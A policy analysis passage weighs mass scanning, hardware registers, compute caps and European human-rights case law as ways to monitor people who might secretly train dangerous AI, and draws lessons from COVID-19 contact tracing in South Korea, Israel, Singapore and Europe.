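| False alarms | about 400,000 | about 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | about 1 in 4,000 | about 5 in 6 |

Both columns assume the same detector. In data centres, inspectors could visit all 12 flagged sites within a few weeks and expect to find a violation at most of them. With home devices, a two-hour first look at each alarm would occupy more than 400 people full-time for a year. These figures assume that the scanner checks each device only once. If it scanned every month and made new errors at the same rate each time, it would raise 4.8 million false alarms a year.

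For half of the alarms on home devices to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent device in four million. Apple claimed an even lower error rate by requiring 30 matches, since an innocent person is very unlikely to own 30 photos that each happen to resemble a known illegal image. A second test could similarly reduce false alarms about AI. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, investigators would be left with a manageable 400 or so false alarms alongside 98 offenders. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a biologist's training run that wrongly triggered the first test would trigger the second for the same reason.

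Human review would also be harder than it is for images. The EU's temporary law requires a person to confirm new images before a company reports them, and a trained moderator can usually do that at a glance. An expert would have to read a stranger's code to judge a training run. Errors can do lasting damage even with images. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

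The home detector would also miss one offender in a hundred. That is an excellent result for most crimes, but Bostrom's argument is about technologies that a single person could use to destroy a city or worse. Mass scanning might therefore fail to prevent the catastrophes that are supposed to justify it.

### Partial measures

A government could instead keep a register of powerful home hardware. If that narrowed the search from 400 million devices to a million, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and it would still catch 99 offenders if every offender had registered. But offenders would have the most reason not to register. They could buy second-hand cards, use cards sold before the register existed or combine weaker cards that it didn't cover. Registration would be most useful for new, expensive equipment such as H100s, and the register itself would reveal little beyond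 who owned which hardware.

Manufacturers could also limit what a card can do. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ether. It released the RTX 3060, which detected the mining algorithm and ran it at about half speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that bypassed it on all the limited cards. Ether mining used a single public algorithm that ran the same way on millions of cards. An unknown training method would be much harder to detect, and a limit on all training would also stop the students and biologists.

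A simpler limit would cap the number of operations a card could perform in a year, whatever they were for. The gaming card in Byrnes's calculation would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a year if it ran at full speed for four hours a day. A cap at that level would not affect most gamers. But about 46 such cards could complete Byrnes's run of 2 × 10²² operations within a year without exceeding the cap, if somebody could make them work together efficiently.

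Privacy-preserving checks would hide most people's files from officials. A card could keep a sealed record of its work and send the authorities only a yes or no on whether it had passed a limit, much like the single bit that Sastry and colleagues recommend for data centres. This is far better than sending them the contents of a laptop, but it would not reduce the number of false alarms, and someone would still have to investigate each one. Owners would also have to trust a rule they might be unable to inspect, running on hardware they were not allowed to alter.

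The least intrusive approach is to search only the computers of people already under suspicion. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, wants searches for abuse material limited this way, with a judge's order, a named suspect and protection for lawyers' communications. This approach would also fit the European test of necessity and American law, which generally requires a warrant to search a home computer. Investigators would first need grounds for suspicion, such as an informant's tip, an unusual purchase or a colleague's concerns. A few friends who bought their graphics cards over several years and told nobody would give investigators very little reason to suspect them.

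## European human-rights limits on monitoring AI developers

When investigators can't narrow their suspicion to a small group, a government may want to keep records on everyone who could do the forbidden work, so that officials can search those records later. European courts have been ruling on such schemes for more than a decade. The leading cases concern phone calls, messages, internet records and work computers, not AI, but a law on monitoring AI developers would face the same test.

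### Two courts and one test

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between 46 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Turkey. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from people who have lost in their own country's courts. If the court finds a violation, the country must fix the problem, and the other governments monitor whether it does.

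The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and the 27 member states when they act within the scope of EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg often interprets it by answering questions from national judges, who must then disregard any national law that conflicts with the answer. The Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect private life, the home and correspondence. The Charter adds separate rights to data protection and freedom of research.

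Both courts start by asking whether a measure interferes with a right. Keeping records about someone's private life already counts, even if nobody reads them. The government then has to pass the proportionality test, which judges apply in five steps:

1. Law. The rules must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee when officials may use them.
2. Aim. The measure must serve a legitimate purpose. National security and fighting crime both qualify, so governments rarely lose at this step.
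3. Suitability. The measure must help achieve that purpose, though it needn't work perfectly.
4. Necessity. No less intrusive measure would work about as well.
5. Balance. The benefit must outweigh the harm to rights. With secret surveillance, judges look closely at who approves it, who supervises it, how long officials keep the data and whether anyone can complain.

The European Court of Human Rights combines the last three steps into the single question of whether the measure is "necessary in a democratic society". Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure also may not destroy the essence of a right, however useful the measure is.

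The Strasbourg court also gives governments some leeway, called the margin of appreciation, which is wide on national security. According to the barrister Milford (2021), the margin is wide for a state's choice of what kind of surveillance to use but narrower for the safeguards. The Luxembourg court is stricter and allows only what is necessary in the strict sense. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Luxembourg court has little say over what a spy agency does with its own equipment. It can intervene when a government makes companies collect or hand over the data.

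### Strasbourg on secret surveillance

Russia required mobile phone companies to install equipment that let its security service, the FSB, listen to calls. Roman Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, sued and lost in the Russian courts because he couldn't show that anyone had listened to his. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled for him. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, the court let him challenge the mere existence of the system because the surveillance was secret, affected every phone user and left people no effective way to contest it. The court found that Russian law didn't clearly define when officials could listen, that the supervisors weren't independent enough, and that nobody told the targets. An AI developer could similarly challenge a secret monitoring system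 without proving that an official had read a particular file.

Employers would probably do much of the monitoring, for instance with the software Scher suggests for work devices. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked an employee to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. It monitored the account, found messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. The Convention binds states rather than companies, but the court held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's judges had failed to protect his privacy. It said they should have asked whether the company had warned him in advance, how much it had read, what reason it had and whether less intrusive monitoring would have worked. *Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees* (2017), from the digital-rights network EDRi, notes that the ruling doesn't forbid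 workplace monitoring. An AI company could therefore monitor its research computers if it told its staff and had a specific reason, such as protecting model weights.

The ruling most helpful to governments is *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, a case journalists and rights groups brought after Edward Snowden's leaks. They challenged Britain's bulk interception, in which its spy agency copied the traffic on selected internet cables and searched it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges held that bulk interception doesn't in itself violate the Convention, because states face threats from people who are good at avoiding detection. But the judges required "end-to-end safeguards", including independent approval at the start, checks at every stage and a review afterwards.

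Britain lost because a minister, instead of an independent body, had approved the warrants. Warrant applications didn't list the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person's email address without prior internal approval. Journalists' confidential material also had too little protection.

One point in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) would weaken a government's case for monitoring its own researchers. The British system targeted communications that people sent or received abroad. The court considered this relevant to proportionality, because a state may have less intrusive ways to get information about people on its own territory.

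*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a law that made messaging services store everyone's messages for six months, keep records of who contacted whom for a year, and help the authorities decrypt messages. In 2017 the FSB demanded the means to decrypt the chats of six Telegram users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

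The court found the storage extremely broad because it covered people who were not suspected of anything. The FSB had direct remote access, so it could read messages without showing the company a judge's approval. The duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it would put all users at risk. The court held that giving officials general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to private life. Russia had left the Convention by then, but the European Audiovisual Observatory considers the judgment highly relevant for all the remaining members. The same reasoning would count against the EU's message-scanning proposal if companies had to weaken encryption to comply.

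Two rulings from February 2026 bear on informants and sting operations. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the court found that Hungary had indiscriminately and without adequate safeguards ordered "integrity testing", in which officials secretly test whether state employees will behave honestly. Two weeks later, in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, it ruled against Bulgaria, whose secret service could place agents inside associations and companies without independent approval, a time limit or notice to the organisations (Vassileva, 2026). The government argued that the organisations could sue the agents, but the court replied that they had no lawful way of finding out about the agents. Governments can still use informants against AI projects, but they would need published rules and outside approval to place one in a laboratory that is not under suspicion.

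### Luxembourg on records about everyone

A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies keep records of every customer's communications for six months to two years. These covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck the directive down because it covered nearly everybody, didn't properly limit who could access the data and required no independent approval before officials could see it. According to the case database Law and Pluralism, the court also thought that keeping and using people's data without telling them was likely to make them feel under constant surveillance.

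Several countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Sweden and Britain, the court held that a government can't order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. It can order them to keep a group's data if objective evidence links that group to serious crime. A court or independent body must approve access first, except in emergencies, and the authorities must notify the people concerned once this can no longer harm the investigation.

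The court made room for national security in October 2020, in cases brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe the result as a hierarchy of purposes:

- For national security, companies may have to keep everyone's traffic and location data, but only while the country faces a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable.
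- For serious crime, they may have to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited time.
- For any crime, they may have to keep customers' names and other identity details.

On the same day, the court ruled that even national security doesn't justify making companies send everyone's data straight to the intelligence agencies, Fortune (2020) reported. A government facing a serious threat may still have companies keep the data. In 2022 the court repeated that fighting serious crime doesn't justify general data retention. That case came from Graham Dwyer, an Irish murderer who was contesting phone evidence, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*.

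*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) loosened the rules again. The case concerned a French agency that matched IP addresses to the names of people who shared pirated music and films. The court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine the two to reconstruct a person's private life. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment as a partial departure from the court's strict approach.

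The court may soon go further. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention if companies kept each kind of data truly separate and stored no more than strictly necessary. He would still reject much of the Belgian law under review, partly because it let companies decide what to keep and for how long. His opinion isn't binding, and the judges have yet to rule.

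### Academic freedom as a separate barrier

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be free of constraint and states to respect academic freedom. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such article, so the European Court of Human Rights protects academics mainly through the right to freedom of expression.

The leading case is *Commission v. Hungary* (2020). A 2017 Hungarian law let a university from outside Europe operate only if its home government had signed an agreement with Hungary and it also taught students in its home country. The rules threatened the Central European University, an American-accredited institution in Budapest. The EU Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken its trade commitments and violated the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It read academic freedom, which Article 13 of the Charter protects, as covering the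 institutions and organisation that scholars depend on as well as what they write and teach. On that reasoning, a government could violate Article 13 by cutting a university laboratory off from the computers it needs, even if it banned no papers. By the time of the ruling, the university had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

A government can limit Article 13 if the restriction passes the proportionality test. Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is harder to limit. It protects freedom of research and contains no clause allowing ordinary laws to restrict that freedom, so the government has to rely on another constitutional value, such as protecting life. The German Constitutional Court defines science as any serious and methodical attempt to find the truth, so Article 5(3) can protect someone working outside a university.

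Yet that court also decided the closest precedent for registering AI developers. In 2010 it upheld a partly public register of fields with genetically modified plants, including research trials, reasoning that the legislature could take precautions while scientists still disagreed about the long-term effects. A German government would probably cite that ruling, although a list of fields reveals much less than a list of people and their skills.

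The EU's AI Act regulates AI products and mostly doesn't cover laboratory research. It exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Somebody looking for Byrnes's algorithm would therefore usually have no obligations under the Act. The EU could repeal these exemptions by passing another law, but Article 13 would still apply.

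### Testing a register of AI developers

Suppose an EU country hears that someone has found a cheap way to train advanced AI. Its parliament requires everyone able to train such a system, about 20,000 people, to register with the security service. Cloud companies, and software on registered people's own computers, must log every computing job, including who ran it, when, on which chips and with which program. The security service can read these logs at any time and keeps them for two years.

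The law would interfere with private life as soon as it took effect, because *Zakharov* doesn't require proof that anybody read a log. The EU Court of Justice's data-retention cases are about communications companies, so the court would have to extend them to companies that rent out chips. It probably would, since the Charter's right to data protection isn't limited to phone calls. If the service installed the software and collected the logs itself, that work might fall outside EU law, in which case only the European Court of Human Rights and the national constitution would limit it.

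The law would do badly on clarity because "able to train advanced AI" describes what people know, and a statistics student or a retired engineer couldn't tell whether they had to register. The government would pass the second step easily, since preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim. It would probably also pass the third, because logs could reveal an unusual training run. Challengers would object that only honest people register, but a measure can be suitable even if some offenders escape it.

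Whether the monitoring was necessary would depend on how much hardware dangerous training requires. As long as it requires a large data centre, the government should lose, because records of chip sales would serve the same purpose with far less intrusion. If ten H100s were enough, the government could argue convincingly that it needed some monitoring of small operators. But it would still have to explain why it needed program names when hours of use might be enough, and why it had to monitor 20,000 people when most had no suitable hardware. The British case would count against the government, because these developers live within reach of its own police and courts.

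The government's case would be weakest at the final step. The service could read logs without anyone's approval, much as the FSB could in *Podchasov*. It would never tell the people concerned, and the law would have no end date. The logs would also expose unpublished research, so a university could add a claim under Article 13.

A parliament that wanted the law to survive could change it as follows.

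| | First version | Revised version | Rulings behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Anyone able to train advanced AI | About 1,000 people who control more than eight H100s' worth of chips or work with the method at a named laboratory | *Tele2/Watson* |
| What companies log | Every job and program | Chip-hours only, in a file separate from names | *La Quadrature* (2024) |
| Who can look | The security service, at any time | The service, after a judge approves a search on a named person and the company sees the approval | *Tele2/Watson*, *Podchasov* |
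| Notice | None | A clear explanation at registration, and a letter after a search once it can't harm the investigation | *Zakharov*, *Tele2/Watson* |
| Expiry | None | Companies delete logs after six months, and the law lapses after two years unless a court finds that the threat remains | *La Quadrature* (2020) |
| Unpublished research | No protection | A judge must separately approve opening it | *Big Brother Watch*, *Commission v. Hungary* |

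The European Court of Human Rights would probably accept the revised law. The EU Court of Justice might too, if the government had real evidence that the method existed and was dangerous. Keeping names separate from the logs wouldn't take the scheme outside data-protection law. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded records needn't be personal data for someone who can't realistically identify the people in them, but here the service could match codes to names with a judge's order.

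Two of the revisions could fail in practice. Belgium adopted "targeted" retention by area, but Berthélémy and Lund say its criteria cover almost the whole country. They also report that France and Denmark have in effect made the national-security exception permanent. The revised law therefore needs a court to examine fresh evidence of the threat, in addition to a vote in parliament.

The revised law would also be much less useful. Like any hardware register, it would miss people who used only a few gaming cards or didn't register. If the government lowered the hardware limit enough to include ordinary computer owners, the court would have much the same reason to object as it had to the first version.

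### Whether Europe would permit more

Some scholars think that European courts no longer pose much of an obstacle to monitoring. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights required officials to have a reasonable suspicion about a person before intercepting their communications, but it later accepted bulk interception as useful, as Strasbourg Observers recounts. Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021) argues that *Big Brother Watch* endorses bulk surveillance as long as the procedure is right. Another post, *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), examines a Swedish case decided the same day and agrees with critics who saw a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the EU Court of Justice's 2024 ruling a major U-turn and attributes it to governments that had refused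 to obey earlier rulings. On this view, a government could log everybody's computing if it added approval by a judge, oversight by an inspector and careful record-keeping.

But governments have kept losing in court. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria since 2021, and TVN24 reports that it found three violations in the Polish case, including in the retention of communications data. In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found a French law on police data collection disproportionate, according to EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling*. National judges also apply these rulings. According to heise online's *Czech Republic*, the Czech Supreme Court rejected blanket retention of phone and internet records and didn't accept the war in Ukraine as a reason for it. Even Szpunar, whose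 proposal would help governments most, found the Belgian law too broad and too vague.

The critics are right about the direction of the law. Judges now spend more time on how a state watches people than on whether it may watch them, which favours a government that has good lawyers and can show a real threat. But in most of these cases the state had collected data on where people were or whom they contacted. A log detailed enough to distinguish a forbidden training run from a biologist's would come much closer to revealing content, which is where *Podchasov* is strictest. European courts would probably permit a broad record of who used how much computing, especially if the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar, but they are much less likely to let an agency read what everyone's programs were doing.

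Winning in court doesn't always stop surveillance. Belgium has twice replaced its data retention law after losing, and Vassileva expects the *Green Alliance* ruling to change little in Bulgaria. Jan Cibulka, the journalist in the Czech case, won in April 2025, but the state's appeal didn't fail until January 2026, according to EDRi's *Czech ministry apologizes to journalist for blanket collection of mobile phone data*.

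## COVID-19 contact tracing as a test of emergency surveillance

A democratic government that uses surveillance has to satisfy the courts and keep the public's support, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested both. From early 2020, governments traced the movements and meetings of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. Because governments used very different tools against the same virus, their experience is the best recent evidence of which kinds of monitoring the public will accept in an emergency, and for how long.

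### What each design let officials see

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has been near, so that they can stay at home before infecting others. Health workers usually do this by interviewing patients, which is slow and depends on the patients' memory and honesty.

Some governments used records that companies already held. Phone companies know roughly where their customers are because phones regularly signal to nearby masts, and card companies know where people shop. People did not have to install anything and could not refuse. Officials could see where an infected person had been and, from the phone records, who else had been there.

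Other governments asked people to install an app that shared data with a central server. Norway's app uploaded users' GPS positions. Singapore's TraceTogether recorded only which phones had been near each other and kept the log on each user's phone. Infected users uploaded their logs, and the government could match the codes in them to phone numbers. Officials could therefore see whom an infected user had been near, but not where.

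Apple and Google built a decentralised system, which Germany and Britain adopted. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changes them every few minutes and stores the codes it receives. Users who test positive can choose to upload their own codes. Other phones download the list, compare it with the codes they have stored and warn their owners of any match. The server has no record of who met whom. But officials learn little about how the disease is spreading, and the system works only if infected people upload their codes.

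### South Korea and Taiwan

In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. Parliament then let health officials collect location records, card payment records and camera footage during an epidemic without the consent or warrant that Korean law normally requires. In March 2020 the government launched a system that could work out a patient's movements within ten minutes, according to *National Disaster Management System*, a study of the country's response.

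Phone masts stand 50 to 100 metres apart in central Seoul, so a search around one patient also picks up many bystanders. In May 2020, after an outbreak in nightclubs in the Itaewon district, officials could reach only 2,032 of 4,961 visitors by phone. Some had written false names at the door because they feared officials would expose their sexual orientation. The government used mast records to find people who had been nearby, and Seoul offered anonymous tests. In August, officials obtained the phone numbers of 10,576 people who had spent more than half an hour near a political rally, as Koo reported in *'Hidden Rally Visitors' 10,576 Identified Using Base Station Data*. The officials wanted to offer these people tests, but such a list could also help a government find its opponents.

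South Koreans objected most to officials publishing patients' details. Local governments posted where patients had been, often with their age and sex, and the public identified and ridiculed some patients. In March 2020 the National Human Rights Commission cited a survey in which people feared this publicity more than the disease, and warned that it could deter them from getting tested. The health agency cut back the details released, and in September parliament barred officials from publishing patients' age and sex.

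Contact tracing remained popular in South Korea. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed South Korean surveys in *A Study on Personal Information Protection amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* and found that most people didn't regard the tracing as an excessive invasion of privacy. In April 2024, nearly four years after the Itaewon records were collected, the Constitutional Court upheld their collection, according to *South Korea*, a summary of pandemic rulings by COVID and Constitutionalism.

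According to *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy*, by July 2021 South Korea had failed to find the source of infection in 21.4% of its cases, compared with 60.9% in Japan, which was much more reluctant to use personal data. But the two countries also differed in testing and in how many cases their tracers had to handle, so surveillance can't explain the whole gap.

Taiwan used phone masts for a narrower purpose, to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. If someone's phone left the area or went dead, the system alerted local officials and the police. The tracking was compulsory, but it applied only to people under a quarantine order, who knew about it and when it would end.

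### Israel's security service

In March 2020 Israel's government turned to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace the contacts of COVID-19 patients. The agency had a counter-terrorism database, called the Tool, that had collected records of all Israelis' communications for nearly two decades. According to *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021), the public learned of the database only when the pandemic began. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet a patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the names of people who had been near the patient for at least 15 minutes. Those people then got a text message telling them to isolate.

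The Supreme Court of Israel first ruled on the tracking that April, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). The law let the government give the Shin Bet extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests". The court held that this phrase covered civilian matters only when there was a severe and imminent danger to the public, and that the virus posed such a danger. It also held that urgency justifies less as time passes, so the government would need a new, temporary law to continue the tracking beyond the end of the month. A majority of the court required journalists' consent before the Shin Bet traced their contacts, to protect their sources.

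Parliament passed the law in July 2020. It let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time if there was no suitable alternative. In practice the government renewed the authorisation almost automatically and did too little to develop an alternative, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021).

By August 2020 the Shin Bet's tracking had identified 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients, and 17,719 of those contacts (3.5%) tested positive, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. Among contacts found through interviews, about 24% tested positive. The comparison favors interviews because patients readily name their families, whom they are most likely to infect. The Health Ministry calculated a rate of 7.3% for the Shin Bet's second round of tracking after leaving out relatives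 and duplicates. The Shin Bet also found almost 30% of all patients, by the Comptroller's count.

Officials found that about 40% of the isolation messages they examined were unjustified, sometimes because the Tool couldn't distinguish between people on different floors of a building. Recipients could appeal, but they had to stay isolated until they got an answer. The auditor also found four incidents in which the Shin Bet broke its own rules in ways that could affect privacy.

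On 1 March 2021 the court ruled by six votes to one that the government could no longer track all patients. From mid-March it could use the Shin Bet mainly for patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers or couldn't remember whom they had met, according to ACRI (2021), a civil-rights group that had brought the case. The judges left the law in force but criticised the government for ignoring better interviews, possible civilian tools and the arrival of vaccines. Justice Isaac Amit called Israel "the only Western democracy that enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the virus, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, replied that the tracking had saved 500 lives, according to AFP. The auditor's figures make some benefit plausible, but they don't show how many of the patients found through tracking would have been found without it.

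Ravia and Hammer (2021) report in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov’t to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* that parliament had ended the tracking by the end of March. The government revived it that November in response to the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations that lasted five days. The court upheld the regulations because they were brief and narrow in scope. But members of parliament from both sides opposed a longer law, and the government let the regulations lapse.

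### Apps that people could refuse

Amnesty International's *Norway* (2020) describes Norway's app, Smittestopp, as one of the most alarming Amnesty had examined in Europe and the Middle East. In June 2020 Norway's data protection authority warned that it would temporarily ban the app from processing personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Norway Halts Coronavirus Tracking App Over Privacy Concerns* (2020) reports that the authority considered the app too invasive now that infections had slowed. According to Science Norway's *Norway’s coronavirus tracing app halted by Data Protection Authority*, the health institute stopped collecting data and promised to delete what it had, though its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, warned that this would weaken the country's defences. That December Norway released a new app built on the Apple and Google system.

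Germany changed its plan before it had collected any data. Kim and colleagues describe how the government first sought power over phone location data, then chose Bluetooth after meeting criticism. Britain also changed its approach, testing a centralised app on the Isle of Wight before switching to the decentralised system.

The British app offers the best evidence that a contact-tracing app can help without showing officials who met whom. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated in two ways how many cases it averted in England and Wales from September to December 2020. The first method combined the number of warnings with the chance that a warned person was infected and assumptions about how well people isolated, and gave an estimate of 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compared similar neighbouring areas with different rates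 of app use, and gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). This higher figure may be too high, since people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways.

Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Other countries got less from the same technology. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, estimated that Canada's less widely used app averted about 6,000 to 11,000 infections over several months of 2021.

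About 6% of the people the British app warned in 2020 later reported a positive test. That is similar to the Shin Bet's rate, although the two countries tested people differently. A court applying the proportionality test would struggle to call a spy agency's database necessary if an app that hides people's movements was about as accurate. Israel also had a voluntary app, but only about 900,000 people used it by August 2020. In one week, more people removed it (74,000) than downloaded it (71,600). ACRI argued that the compulsory tracking made people less willing to install the app.

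### When police wanted the data

Singapore holds regular elections, but one party has governed it since 1959 and it restricts protest and the press more than the other countries discussed here. The government promised to use TraceTogether data only against the virus, but on 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The police had asked for it once, after a murder in May 2020. The ministry later said they learned nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app.

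The news caused an outcry. Within a month, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and some drug trafficking, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). The South China Morning Post reported that lawmakers would have to approve any addition to the list. The law reduced police access, but it made permanent an exception that the government had told people didn't exist.

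More liberal countries had similar problems. In 2021, police in the German city of Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall after he left a restaurant. Through the local health office, and without a legal basis, they got the details of 21 other guests from Luca, a commercial check-in app. They couldn't have got these from Germany's official app because it didn't keep a list of guests. Not keeping the data protects people much better than promising not to misuse it, because a later minister can break the promise.

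### What made people accept tracking

The table shows how many people each system reached and what became of it.

| Place | Could people refuse? | Reach | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | Nearly every phone and card | Routine use ended in 2022, but the legal powers remain |
| Israel | No | Every mobile phone | The law expired in July 2021, but the Shin Bet kept its database |
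| Taiwan | No | People in quarantine | The main emergency law lapsed in June 2023 |
| Norway (first app) | Yes | 1.6 million downloads, almost 600,000 active users | Halted in June 2020 |
| Germany | Yes | More than 45 million downloads | Warnings stopped in 2023 |
| England and Wales | Yes | About 16.5 million regular users, 28% of the population | Closed in April 2023 |
| Singapore | At first | More than 70% of residents by December 2020 | Shut down in 2023, with almost all data deleted |

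Uptake is an imperfect measure of consent. Uptake in Singapore was high partly because people knew that public places would soon require the app or an equivalent token, as MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* points out.

Surveys give a more direct measure. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 responses in 15 countries. They used experiments and natural differences in people's exposure to the pandemic to test how fear affected support for rights. When worry about health rose by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than 84% of the population), willingness to give up rights rose by 68% to 83% of the difference between the average Chinese and the average American respondent. In an earlier version of the paper, Alsan and colleagues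 also found that people's answers matched their behaviour, such as whether they wanted a tracing app.

Support changed during the pandemic, but it depended on perceived danger to about the same degree throughout. That fits what happened in Norway, where falling infections weakened the case for the app. In every country, people with lower incomes, less education or a minority background were less willing to give up rights, so an average can hide strong objections from those with more reason to fear the state. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (2023), by the same team, studied 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who were told about Chinese and South Korean restrictions became less willing to sacrifice their own rights.

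Limits on time and purpose mattered more than whether tracing was voluntary. South Koreans accepted compulsory tracing, probably because they remembered MERS and could see cases falling, while many Norwegians and Israelis didn't install voluntary apps. Israel's court accepted five days of narrow tracking but not a year of general tracking, and the largest disputes in South Korea and Singapore were about officials publishing the data or using it for other purposes.

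Most of these systems also closed within about three years, a better record than American invention secrecy orders have, so the fear that emergency surveillance never ends turned out to be exaggerated. But the laws and databases that existed before the emergency usually outlasted it. South Korea still has its epidemic law and Israel still has its database, so either country could resume surveillance within days.

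### Would people accept the same for AI?

Governments could show the public daily counts of COVID-19 patients and deaths. A hidden AI project might show no sign of danger until it succeeded, so the public would have to accept monitoring based on a prediction, and perhaps on secret evidence. Israel's court let the government act under uncertainty, and Deputy President Hanan Melcer explicitly endorsed precaution against an uncertain catastrophe. But by then the virus had killed about 200 people in Israel, and the court still required the danger to be imminent. The danger from a small group that might some day find Byrnes's algorithm would be unlikely to count as imminent.

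People also had a personal reason to cooperate with contact tracing, since a warning could keep them from infecting their parents. A researcher gets no such personal benefit when an agency monitors their computer. Everyone benefits if the monitoring prevents a disaster, but nobody would see that it had. Monitoring only AI researchers might still be politically easier than contact tracing because most voters would not be monitored, but that would be little evidence that it treated the researchers fairly.

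The greatest difference between contact tracing and AI monitoring is that hardly anyone was trying to become infected in secret. The decentralised apps protected privacy well because they warned only the phone's owner, who then decided what to do. A device scanner that told only the owner about a forbidden training run would be useless. Even in the pandemic, people with fairly ordinary reasons to hide defeated the paper lists in Itaewon, and one murder suspect avoided TraceTogether by not installing it. Someone running a secret AI project would have a much stronger reason to evade monitoring. AI monitoring would therefore have to be compulsory and show officials who was doing what, which makes Israel's programme a closer precedent than Britain's app.

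Surveillance to govern AI would also be harder to correct than contact tracing. Laboratory tests showed whether each contact was infected, so Israel's auditor could work out that only one in 28 was. No such test exists for a suspicious computation, and officials who found no secret projects couldn't tell whether there were none or they had missed them. The pandemic ended, but a cheap training method would stay dangerous for as long as people remembered it.

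The best counterargument is that a serious AI accident could change opinion just as quickly. Almost nobody was asking for location tracking in 2019, but according to Cahane, the Shin Bet began tracing patients around 8 March 2020, a week before it had legal authority. South Korea adopted its powers in response to an outbreak that killed 38 people, so the accident might not need to be very large. If people respond to danger as steadily as Alsan and colleagues found, a visible AI disaster would probably make many of them willing to accept controls they would reject today.

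I think this argument is right about how such monitoring could start, but less convincing about how long it could last. Fear after a single accident would fade unless more accidents followed, but the monitoring would have to continue. Israelis had lived with the virus for 21 months when Omicron arrived, and their parliament still wouldn't support another round of tracking. An accident at a large company would also be a stronger reason for inspecting data centres than for searching home computers.

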